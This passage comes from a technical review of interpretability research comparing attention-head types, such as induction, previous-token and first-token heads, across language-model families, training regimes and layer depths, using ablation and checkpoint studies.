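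*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, also found differences between families in how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. The Qwen models all used a few localized attention heads to write the signal the task needs. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Models in one family usually share much of their training data and methods, so the consistency within Qwen can't show which shared feature is responsible.

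### How many heads carry induction?

Complex tasks can have several solutions, so a simpler task like induction should be more likely to rely on the same heads in different models. Xu reports that a circuit of three to six heads is necessary for induction in every model tested, but the number of heads actually varies more widely than that.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
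| GPT-2-style 124M | 6, of which 3 are previous-token heads | 16.1% to 0.85% |
| Pythia 160M | 2 | 4.7% to 0.05% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 3.7% to 0.0% |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% to 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% to 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% to 0.00% |

In each model, a small share of the heads is necessary for what little induction the test detects. The evidence is weakest for OLMoE, where removing one random set of heads did almost as much damage. That set may have been an unlucky draw, since removing larger random sets in eight trials left accuracy at 6.7% on average, above that of the intact model. On ordinary web text, at positions where the next word had already appeared, removing the four OLMoE heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

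The relation between head types is also consistent across models. Removing the previous-token heads lowered induction accuracy to zero in OLMo and Pythia 1B, and to 0.3% in OLMoE, as the standard two-step circuit predicts. In IOI, by contrast, the same heads have opposite effects in different models.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found much larger numbers for some models by removing heads one after another until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. Pythia uses multi-head attention, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention.

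| Model | Induction | IOI | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | More than 20 | 5 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 2 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 3 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The two induction tests use nearly the same text, a random pair A B followed later by another A, but measure different things. Xu counts how often B is the model's first choice. Venkatesh measures the loss on B, which changes even when B is far from the top choice. In Pythia-1.4B, the loss is 5.8 nats lower than chance. If chance means a uniform guess among about 50,000 tokens, the remaining loss is about 5 nats, or a probability under 1% for B on a typical prompt, so low accuracies like Xu's are to be expected.

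The two measures can give very different counts for the same model. Suppose 20 heads each raise the logit of B by 0.3. As long as B is improbable, removing each head adds about 0.3 to the loss, so it takes 16 removals to lose 80% of the benefit. But B may be the top prediction on only a few prompts, and by a narrow margin. Removing three heads lowers its logit by 0.9, which could put another token ahead on nearly all of those prompts. A few heads can therefore be necessary for correct answers even when many more contribute to the prediction.

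In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-160M's loss is 7.7 nats worse than chance, which suggests a fault in the test more than a missing head type. Venkatesh concludes from this loss that the model has no measurable induction circuit. But the model's best head gives 67% of its attention to the correct position, and Xu found that the model does some induction and loses it when two heads are removed.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

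Venkatesh attributes the low counts in Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, reasoning that shared values create a bottleneck. If this were right, circuits would be easier to find in many newer models than in Pythia. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison has several problems.

Each removal disables one head in Pythia, but in Qwen2.5 it disables a shared value head and every query head in its group, which is six query heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. Six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore disable as many as 42 query heads, more than the 28 disabled in Pythia-6.9B. This difference may account for much of the apparent concentration.

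The IOI and factual-recall results also depend heavily on the first layer. In each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, removing one particular first-layer value head does the most damage to both tasks. The 1.5B model has only two value heads per layer, so removing one disables half of the first layer's attention. Since the same removal harms two unrelated tasks, the results suggest that it damages input processing in general. Xu saw such damage in the 51-million-parameter model, where removing all 16 first-layer heads raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96.

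As a control, Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle layers. This did no harm, but it can't rule out that removing first-layer heads damages the model generally. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the first-layer removal would test this. Qwen2.5-0.5B provides better evidence that IOI depends on a few heads, because its most important IOI heads are in the last layer, although the removal still disables half of that layer's heads.

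The IOI counts are also hard to compare because the Pythia models barely did the task on these prompts. Pythia-1.4B had a logit difference of 0.41, whereas the smaller Pythia-1B reached 4.00 on Xu's prompts. Removing 80% of Pythia-1.4B's preference means lowering the logit difference by only a third of a logit. The factual recall tests used different prompt formats and different sets of facts for the two families. Venkatesh's table also lists one removal for Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the text lists eight.

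Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that only matched models with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. Xu's results show that concentration can vary even among models without grouped-query attention. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both use multi-head attention, but the full effect on induction takes 6 to 11 heads in Pythia and 2 in OLMo.

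## Varying the training data and the length of training

If induction heads form because text repeats, changing how much the training text repeats should change whether they form. Researchers have tested this by altering the training data. They have also tracked heads during training, which matters because the released models compared so far were trained on very different amounts of text. Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion tokens, and OLMoE on more than 5 trillion.

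### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. One was an ordinary model with Pythia's settings. For the other they used a method called HAPAX, which leaves the text intact but ignores the model's errors on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. The ignored positions are

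$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some earlier } i \,\}$$

HAPAX removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. In "Harry Potter smiled. Harry Potter left", for example, it removes the second "Potter" but keeps the second "Harry", because induction can't predict a single repeated token.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Two more pairs of runs, with different seeds and hardware, gave 8 and 9 heads for ordinary training and 1 and 2 for HAPAX. At the end of the main runs, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at continuing a repeated random sequence.

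The HAPAX model also had fewer tokens to learn from, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control that ignored the same number of positions at random. After 5,000 steps, the control continued 93.5% of the random sequences correctly, the ordinary model 93.7%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The difference came from repetition, as Tom Lieberum had suspected.

Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to block induction heads without changing what the model was rewarded for. When they penalized the prefix-matching attention pattern, the model still learned to copy, by attending one position further along. In a 160-million-parameter model, they reset the weights of every head that scored above 0.3, and the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. These failures support the theory at least as well as the main result does, because the models kept learning to copy as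 long as copying lowered the loss. The first failure also shows that a model can copy without any head that passes the usual attention test.

### Why some prefix matching remains

Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads can use their output. To test this, they inserted the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head, taken from the ordinary model at step 5,000, into the same network with untrained weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest afterward also ranked among the top five in the finished model.

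Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the HAPAX model, which started from the same initial weights, also rose in this test. Some heads may therefore begin training with a slight advantage, which could help explain why a new seed changes which heads do induction. Still, 0.122 is far below the score of a working induction head.

The HAPAX loss gives another reason for prefix matching to survive. At every position that counts toward the loss, the correct token is never one that followed the current token earlier in the context. The model can lower its loss by ruling those tokens out, and a head has to attend to them before it can lower their logits. This fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores suppressed the token that induction would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. HAPAX therefore discourages copying as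 well as removing the reward for it, and a loss that only removed the reward might leave more induction heads in place.

Other head types still formed, including function-vector heads and heads that copy whole words. On 34 few-shot tasks whose answers can't be worked out by copying, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples shared the correct answer, the HAPAX model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

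The experiment also suggests that much of Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score reflects copying. In the additional runs, the gain from a longer context peaked at 0.45 nats under ordinary training, but under HAPAX it stayed near zero and then turned negative.

### How much repetition is enough

HAPAX compares ordinary text with an extreme case. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied repetition by degrees, using a two-layer GPT-2 model with 50 million parameters. They described a text by two numbers:

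- frequency, the share of tokens that complete a sequence of the form A B ... A;
- reliability, the probability that B comes next.

They built training texts from the word-pair statistics of English web pages and imposed 60 combinations of the two. Induction heads formed in some and not in others, and the boundary between them is roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

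B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens complete such a sequence, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do.

Reliability matters more than frequency. A text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as one with the values reversed, but only the first produced induction heads. In these terms, HAPAX does not change frequency but sets reliability to zero for the tokens that count toward the loss.

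Similarly, no induction heads formed when Aoyama and colleagues selected unaltered web text so that only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair. They also didn't form when the model processed 16 tokens or fewer at a time, presumably because such short passages rarely contain repetition.

In a last experiment, they generated text from artificial tables of which token follows which. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even at the highest frequency and reliability, although other measures showed partial induction. Two other properties of language, word categories and having a few very common words among many rare ones, mattered only near the boundary.

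Most language models train on long passages with a lot of repetition, so they should be well past this boundary. That would explain why researchers keep finding induction heads when they screen released models. A model trained only on very short texts might be an exception. No comparable study has varied the training data to test for successor or copy-suppression heads.

### Predicting when induction heads form

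Aoyama and colleagues also found that the start of induction depends on two training settings, the batch size $B$ (the number of passages per weight update) and the context length $C$ (the number of tokens per passage). The number of tokens a model has seen by then is approximately

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

When the batch size doubles, the heads appear after about 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The formula fits models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Repeating six of the settings with three seeds gave nearly the same times.

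The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986, but this is partly a result of how token counts are calculated. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $B \times C$, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million across the models. A formula that predicted the number of updates only roughly would still have produced a high correlation.

Pythia trains on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per update, so the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. Checkpoints of Pythia 1B agree with this. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that the model's strongest induction head at the end of training had a selectivity of only 3.9 after 1.1 billion tokens, but at least one head had reached 125 by 2.1 billion. Trott placed the rise of previous-token heads in smaller Pythia models at about the same time.

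### Changing the corpus partway through training

Xu trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model for 17,600 steps on FineWeb and then for 8,000 on OpenWebText. The same five induction heads were above the 50-fold threshold at the end of each phase, and their selectivity hardly changed. The share of first-token heads was 20.1% both times.

This is a mild test. FineWeb and OpenWebText are both English web text, so they probably contain similar amounts of repetition. Xu estimates that the second phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens, and the model was already well trained when that phase began. No control model continued on FineWeb for as long, so it is unclear whether any heads would have changed in such a short time. Switching to code or another language would be a stronger test. So would training from scratch on each corpus, because heads that persist after a switch might not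 have formed on the second corpus alone.

### Other languages and speech

Most of the evidence from other languages concerns how a single model handles several languages. *The Same But Different* (2024) translated the "Mary and John" task into Chinese to compare which heads matter and what roles they play. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models used the same components for a prompt and its translation. It then compares the signals these components pass on in mGPT, a multilingual model, for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The signals grouped first by sentence template and then by language.

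A multilingual model has a limited number of heads, and using the same ones for several languages saves capacity. Sharing within one model is therefore weaker evidence of universality than finding the same head types in separately trained models of single languages. *The Same But Different* (2024) includes a comparison of such separately trained models.

Speech differs more from written English than another written language does. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, which turns audio into a sequence of discrete units and processes them like text tokens. The study ranked the model's heads by prefix matching on speech and on text, using prompts that ask the model to read a sentence aloud. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 25 were in the top 50 for both, whereas two random sets of 50 would share two or three on average. Many heads therefore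 apply the same rule to both kinds of input.

Removing the heads on the speech list badly damaged the model's ability to learn the task from examples. Removing only the 25 that were not on the text list did about as much damage, while removing 50 random heads had little effect.

SpiritLM doesn't show that speech alone would produce induction heads, however, because it began as Llama-2-7B, a text model, and was then trained further on a mixture of speech and text. It probably inherited many of its induction heads and adapted some of them. Pouw and colleagues found lower prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM than in the original Llama-2-7B, even on text, so the additional training may have weakened the heads. Testing a model trained only on speech would show whether induction heads form without text.

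### Turnover after the heads form

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu applied the screen described earlier to a series of checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu found that two-thirds of each model's final induction heads had passed the 50-fold threshold by 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE, which is between 0.3% and 2% of training. The full set was not in place until 80 billion, 3 trillion and 1.7 trillion tokens, respectively.

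The early checkpoints also contained induction heads that later lost the role. To measure the change, Xu compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end, using the Jaccard overlap:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of heads in both sets}}{\text{number of heads in either set}}$$

If the early set is {a, b, c} and the final set is {b, c, d}, two of the four distinct heads are in both, so the overlap is 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The three models scored 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29. The paper does not list the head counts below together, but they follow from its other figures.

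| Model | Early heads | Final heads | In both | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The scores are similar for different reasons. OLMo went from one head to three and kept the original, so its overlap of 0.33 is the highest possible for sets of those sizes. Only Pythia and OLMoE replaced heads, and each lost three of its first five. Keeping two of five is still far more overlap than chance would give, since random sets of these sizes would rarely share even one head.

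Some of the lost heads had been among the strongest. In OLMoE, the selectivity of L7H15 fell from 165 to 3 and that of L6H1 from 156 to 1, both far below the threshold. The overlap also stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. Tigges and colleagues saw the same kind of replacement in the IOI circuit. Xu had only one training run of each model, so which heads change, and perhaps how many, may depend on the seed.

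### What became of the lost heads

A head can lose the induction pattern and still help with induction. Xu tested this at the end of training by removing the heads that had lost the pattern and measuring accuracy on the induction test. Accuracy was only about 4% to 5% before the removal.

| Heads removed | What they had become | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, the three lost heads | First-token heads | +0.3 |
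| OLMoE, L10H2 | First-token head | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, L6H1 | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, all the lost heads | Both kinds | −4.0 |

When the lost heads first formed, removing them lowered performance by about 10 points in both models. By the end of training, those in Pythia no longer contributed. In OLMoE, the head that had become a first-token head no longer contributed either, but L6H1, which had become a duplicate-token head, still did. This difference within OLMoE suggests that whether a lost head still matters depends on its new role, not on whether the model is a mixture of experts. But the evidence comes from a few heads, and only OLMoE had any that became duplicate-token heads.

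Another head in OLMoE, L3H15, supports the idea that duplicate-token heads help. It was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never passed the induction screen, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by about 0.5.

Xu explains this by treating the detection of an earlier copy of the current token as a step in the induction circuit. That fits pointer arithmetic rather than key composition, but Llama-style models like OLMoE normally can't use pointer arithmetic. Duplicate-token heads might instead signal that the current token is a repeat, which would make later heads more likely to copy. Whatever the mechanism, counting only the heads that pass the induction screen misses some heads that induction depends on.

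### Comparing models trained on different amounts of text

First-token heads accumulate during training. Xu found none that lost the role in any of the three models, so a model trained for longer will tend to have more of them. The table shows their share of all heads at roughly comparable points in training, with exact token counts in brackets.

| Tokens seen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
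|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 billion | 30% (21B) | 0% (23B) | 4% (20B) |
| About 100 billion | 46% (80B) | 7% (117B) | 42% (104B) |
| About 300 billion | 58% (300B) | 70% (264B) | 51% (419B) |
| End of training | 58% (300B) | 81% (3,048B) | 76% (5,117B) |

The finished OLMoE has a much larger share of first-token heads than the finished Pythia, but at 300 to 400 billion training tokens OLMoE's share is smaller than Pythia's. Much of the difference between the finished models comes from OLMoE's training, which was 17 times longer. A study that used only the final checkpoints could wrongly attribute the difference to the mixture of experts or to the training data.

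Xu concludes from these curves that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than first-token heads in OLMo and OLMoE. But this compares the appearance of the first few induction heads with the point at which half of all heads attend to the first token, a far more demanding threshold. The first individual first-token heads appeared by 10 billion tokens in OLMo and by 20 billion in OLMoE, at about the same time as the first induction heads. The two types differ more clearly afterward, when induction heads remain few and first-token heads become the majority.

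Training length hardly affects whether a model has induction heads, since all of these models had them within about the first 1% of training. It does affect how many a model has. The finished models have nearly the same number, but their early checkpoints did not, so a difference of a few heads between finished models can't be attributed to architecture or data without checking earlier checkpoints.

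Percentages of training can also mislead. OLMo had two-thirds of its final induction heads after 0.3% of training and Pythia after 2%, although Pythia needed fewer tokens. Absolute token counts are better for comparing models, along with batch size and context length, which also affect when the heads form. This is largely not a problem when comparing Pythia models of different sizes, because they were all trained on the same data for the same number of steps.

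## Where in the network each head type sits

Researchers can compare layer positions, like training time, in absolute terms or as a share of the total. Layer 5 is almost halfway through a 12-layer model but less than a quarter of the way through a 24-layer one. The published positions of head types vary too much on either scale for researchers to know where to look for them in a new model, although some types have to come before others.

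### Measuring relative depth

Count the layers from zero, and let $\ell$ be the number of a layer in a model with $L$ layers. Its relative depth is

$$d = \frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

which is 0 for the first layer and 1 for the last. Bali and colleagues count from one and divide by the number of layers, which gives $(\ell+1)/L$, and a third option is $\ell/L$. Layer 6 of a 12-layer model has a depth of 0.55, 0.58 or 0.50, depending on the formula. The first two formulas differ most at the first layer, by $1/L$, or 0.08 in a 12-layer model and 0.02 in a 48-layer one.

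Small differences between papers are therefore meaningless. Chance matters even more in shallow models. Trott found a one-layer shift between seeds of Pythia-14M, which changes the relative depth by 0.2 because the model has only six layers.

### Previous-token and induction heads

Xu identifies the strongest previous-token head in each of six models. Xu also lists every head that passes the induction screen, except in Pythia 410M, where the list covers three of 11.

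| Model (layers) | Strongest previous-token head | Relative depth | Induction heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style 124M (12) | L6H9 | 0.55 | L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8, L8H10 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Pythia 160M (12) | L3H2 | 0.27 | L5H0, L8H2 | 0.45–0.73 |
| Pythia 410M (24) | L5H2 | 0.22 | L7H1, L8H6, L11H14 | 0.30–0.48 |
| Pythia 1B (16) | L3H5 | 0.20 | L4H4, L7H0, L7H1 | 0.27–0.47 |
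| OLMo 1B (16) | L11H10 | 0.73 | L2H11, L4H12, L12H8 | 0.13–0.80 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (16) | L8H10 | 0.53 | L5H10, L7H0, L9H8, L12H14 | 0.33–0.80 |

The strongest previous-token head sits a fifth of the way up the network in one model and nearly three quarters of the way up in another. Its depth differs by a factor of two even between the two 12-layer models, which have the same number of heads.

The order of the heads varies less. In the standard induction circuit, the previous-token head has to come before the induction head, and Pythia 1B follows this pattern. Its sharpest previous-token head, L3H5, is one layer below the induction head L4H4, and its second-sharpest, L6H3, is one layer below the other two induction heads.

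OLMo 1B can still fit the rule even though its strongest previous-token head, L11H10, comes after two of the three induction heads and can't feed them, because it also has weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1. In OLMoE, the sharpest previous-token head, L8H10, comes after two of the four induction heads, but the second-sharpest, L0H1, comes before all four. An induction head therefore needs some previous-token head in an earlier layer, but not necessarily the strongest one. Xu removed each model's previous-token heads as a group, so the experiment doesn't identify which of them the induction heads use.

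Induction heads can also be far apart within one model. OLMo has them at depths from 0.13 to 0.80. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, Saanum and colleagues found one in layer 2 and another in layer 19. An average depth would hide this spread, and a search limited to the middle layers would miss some of the heads.

### Function-vector, successor and suppression heads

Function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, tend to sit slightly deeper than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared the two types in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, the researchers gave a model ten examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and recorded the average output $\bar a_h$ of each head $h$. Then they shuffled the answers in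 the examples, which made them useless, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ a_h := \bar a_h) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

Among the top 2% of heads for each type, the induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and the function-vector heads were in slightly later ones. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. The comparison is weakest for the smallest models, where the top 2% is about one head in Pythia-70M and three in GPT-2 small.

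The paper speculates that the deeper heads compute something more abstract. It also found that many of Pythia's function-vector heads began as induction heads. Since a head can't change layers, this could explain the difference in depth only if deeper induction heads were more likely to become function-vector heads, which the paper did not test.

In another experiment, the researchers added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. This restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers in most of the models, but it failed in Pythia-2.8B. The same relative depth worked in models with very different numbers of layers, though it may not be the best depth for each.

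For successor and suppression heads, the published positions are single examples.

| Head | Model (layers) | What it does | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L12H0 | Pythia-1.4B (24) | Promotes the next item in a series | 0.52 |
| L12H12 | Pythia 410M (24) | Lowers the repeated name in the "Mary and John" task | 0.52 |
| L8H9 | Pythia 160M (12) | Same | 0.73 |
| L11H0 | Pythia 1B (16) | Same | 0.73 |
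| L19H1 | GPT-2 medium (24) | Same | 0.83 |
| L10H7 | GPT-2 small (12) | Copy suppression | 0.91 |

A copy-suppression head has to come after the heads whose prediction it weakens, which explains why L10H7 is so close to the end of GPT-2 small. A head that responds only to the repetition of a name could sit earlier. The Pythia heads are deep enough to be either kind, so their position doesn't show which they are. A successor head could probably sit in almost any layer after the first feed-forward network, because the number features that Gould and colleagues studied are already present by then.

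### Four proposed stages of inference

Some researchers have looked for regularities in whole layers instead of single heads. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models process text in four stages. They started with two experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one, they deleted a layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, and in the other, they swapped two neighboring layers.

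The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. That range can't include changes to the first layer, which were catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of neighboring layers seems to matter little there.

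Models with more layers were more robust, partly because one layer makes up about 8% of the layers in a 12-layer model but only 2% in a 48-layer model. Lad and colleagues also point out that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and probably encourages redundancy.

They then added three of Microsoft's Phi models and measured what changes with depth.

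| Proposed stage | Location | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to recent tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Builds a representation of the meaning | Little progress toward the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turns that representation into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens multiply, peaking at about 85% of depth |
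| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removes or weakens candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The deletion and swap experiments separate the ends of the network from the middle, but they don't divide the middle into two stages. To locate that division, Lad and colleagues counted neurons and used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The logit lens can detect a prediction only if the output matrix can decode it, so a model that had computed an answer earlier in some other form would appear to have made no progress.

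An earlier experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), also found the first layer to be special, since deleting any other layer barely affected performance. The paper adds that the first layer is also exceptionally important in ResNets, image-recognition networks with a similar residual design. Image networks have no word pieces to join, so the importance of the first layer isn't good evidence for detokenization in particular.

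In a more direct measurement, Lad and colleagues found that heads in early layers give more of their attention to the preceding five tokens than later heads do. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, head L2H5 gathers the pieces of a four-token word at its last token. But some of the decline with depth could come from first-token heads, which become common above the first few layers and lower the average share of attention going to nearby tokens even if other heads still attend locally. Local attention also occurs in later layers, as in OLMo's L11H10, which is at a depth of 0.73 and attends almost entirely to the preceding token.

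Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. They note that the boundaries are blurred, that stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide differences in how particular kinds of token are processed. The stages are therefore a rough guide to where a head type might be, and don't rule out finding it elsewhere.

### Reading the request before retrieving the answer

A more specific division appears when a model answers a question about a text. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each of their 15 tasks, which included reading comprehension, translation and code, paired a context with a request for one item in it.

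The experiment uses two prompts. Suppose the first has a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the second has a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. Variengien and Winsor ran the model on the second prompt but replaced the residual stream at the last token, after a chosen layer, with the one from the first prompt. The result depended on the layer:

- After an early layer, the model still answered "Bob".
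- After a late layer, it answered "Valencia".
- After a middle layer, it answered "Paris", which applies the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story.

The third result shows that the vector at the last token contained the question but not yet the answer. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, replacing the vector before layer 13 had no effect, and replacing it after layer 27 imposed the first prompt's answer. The mixed answer was strongest at layer 16, a relative depth of 0.52. Across the models that could do this task, it appeared between about 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

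Variengien and Winsor tested only model-task pairs where the model's normal accuracy exceeded 70%. In 98 of these 106 pairs, the probability of the mixed answer was at least 70% of the probability the model normally assigns to the right answer. The method worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector must encode more than the layout of the text.

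The main exception was a pattern-matching task that needs only induction, where the effect peaked in earlier layers and was apparently absent in the large models. The result also doesn't show that models interpret the question in their middle layers. Variengien and Winsor think much of that interpretation happens at the question's own tokens, before attention carries the result to the last token.

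The heads that retrieve the answer vary much more than the layers do. In Pythia-2.8B, head L22H9, at a relative depth of 0.71, helped retrieve the city's name when it was Cusco but contributed little for other cities. Other heads were similarly selective. Two models could therefore divide a task between their layers in the same way without having matching heads, and a single model could use different heads for two questions of the same form.

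Knowing the right layer can help correct a model's errors. Variengien and Winsor inserted text into the stories that caused the models to name the wrong city. They then replaced the middle-layer vector with one from a single prompt that a person had checked. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12B and from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410M, each tested with the inserted text that caused it the most errors.

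### First-token heads and the first two layers

First-token heads have the most consistent position of any head type, at least in the three models that Xu followed through training. None of these models had a first-token head in layer 0 or 1 at any checkpoint. The table shows the counts for two of the models at the end of training.

| Layer | Pythia 1B (8 heads per layer) | OLMo 1B (16 heads per layer) |
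|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 to 12 | 5 to 7 in each | 15 or 16 in each |
| 13 | 4 | 16 |
| 14 | 4 | 14 |
| 15 | 5 | 7 |

Xu calls the layers without first-token heads an architectural floor that holds from the start of training. The earliest checkpoints are weak evidence for this, because an untrained model has no first-token heads in any layer. Later checkpoints are more convincing, especially in OLMo, where nearly every head in layer 3 and above had become a first-token head.

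According to Xu, first-token heads start in the middle of the network and spread outward. This describes Pythia 1B and OLMoE well, where the first ones appeared between layers 6 and 14. But in OLMo, the first appeared in layer 4, and after 117 billion tokens they were still only in layers 3 to 5. By the next checkpoint, they had spread through most of the layers above.

Xu also found that every layer with an induction head contains a first-token head, which is unsurprising because most heads are first-token heads. Some heads count as both. All eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia 1B qualify as first-token heads, including L4H4, the model's strongest induction head.

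L0H31 in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the universal heads described earlier, appears to be an exception to the floor because it is in the first layer and attends overwhelmingly to the first token. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing it lowers coding scores by 47 percentage points and general benchmark scores by 13, so the head isn't idle. The paper bases its claim about attention on a small set of experiments and calls for deeper analysis of the head.

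The choice of test text might explain the conflict. In a model with rotary position encoding, the vectors that reach layer 0 encode only the tokens themselves, so a head there has little basis for identifying the first token unless that token is distinctive. Llama 3.1 normally puts a special marker at the start of each text, which a layer-0 head could learn to recognize. Xu used sequences of random tokens and doesn't mention an opening marker, so a head that depends on one could have gone undetected.

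This explanation doesn't account for the lack of first-token heads in layer 1, where the first position could already look different from the others. Xu also cites an earlier observation that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens, even though that model uses an opening marker too. But one unusual head out of 32 could easily go unnoticed in a description of a whole layer. Running the same screen on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the marker would test the explanation. For now, the floor has been found in three models, with one likely exception in a fourth.

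### Do extra layers stretch the stages or repeat one?

A 48-layer model might go through the same stages as a 12-layer one, with each stage four times as long, so that head types keep their relative depth. Or the extra layers might all extend one stage, perhaps the middle one. Heads near the bottom would then stay at the same layer number, and heads near the top would stay the same distance from the last layer.

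The Pythia heads don't fit simple stretching, in which each head type stays at the same relative depth in a deeper model. From the 12-layer Pythia 160M to the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the strongest previous-token head moves from layer 3 to layer 5, while stretching would put it at about layer 6. The smaller model's induction heads are in layers 5 and 8, which stretching would move to about layers 10 and 17. Of the larger model's 11 induction heads, the three with known locations, including the strongest, are in layers 7, 8 and 11. The other eight could be deeper, and each model is a single training run.

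In the question-answering results, replacing the vector in Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, worked best between layers 39 and 43 for every task. That is a relative depth of 0.49 to 0.54, compared with 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B. This agreement is consistent with stretching, where all the stages grow, but also with growth in the middle stage alone, because a point near the center stays near the center in both cases.

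More useful evidence comes from near the end of the network, where Lad and colleagues found that token-promoting neurons peak at about 85% of depth, or roughly two layers from the end of a 12-layer model and seven from the end of a 48-layer one. This suggests that the last stages stretch as models get deeper. The swap experiment better fits the idea that middle layers repeat the same kind of step, which would make neighboring layers nearly interchangeable. But we would expect the same result if each layer of a stretched stage made only a small change.

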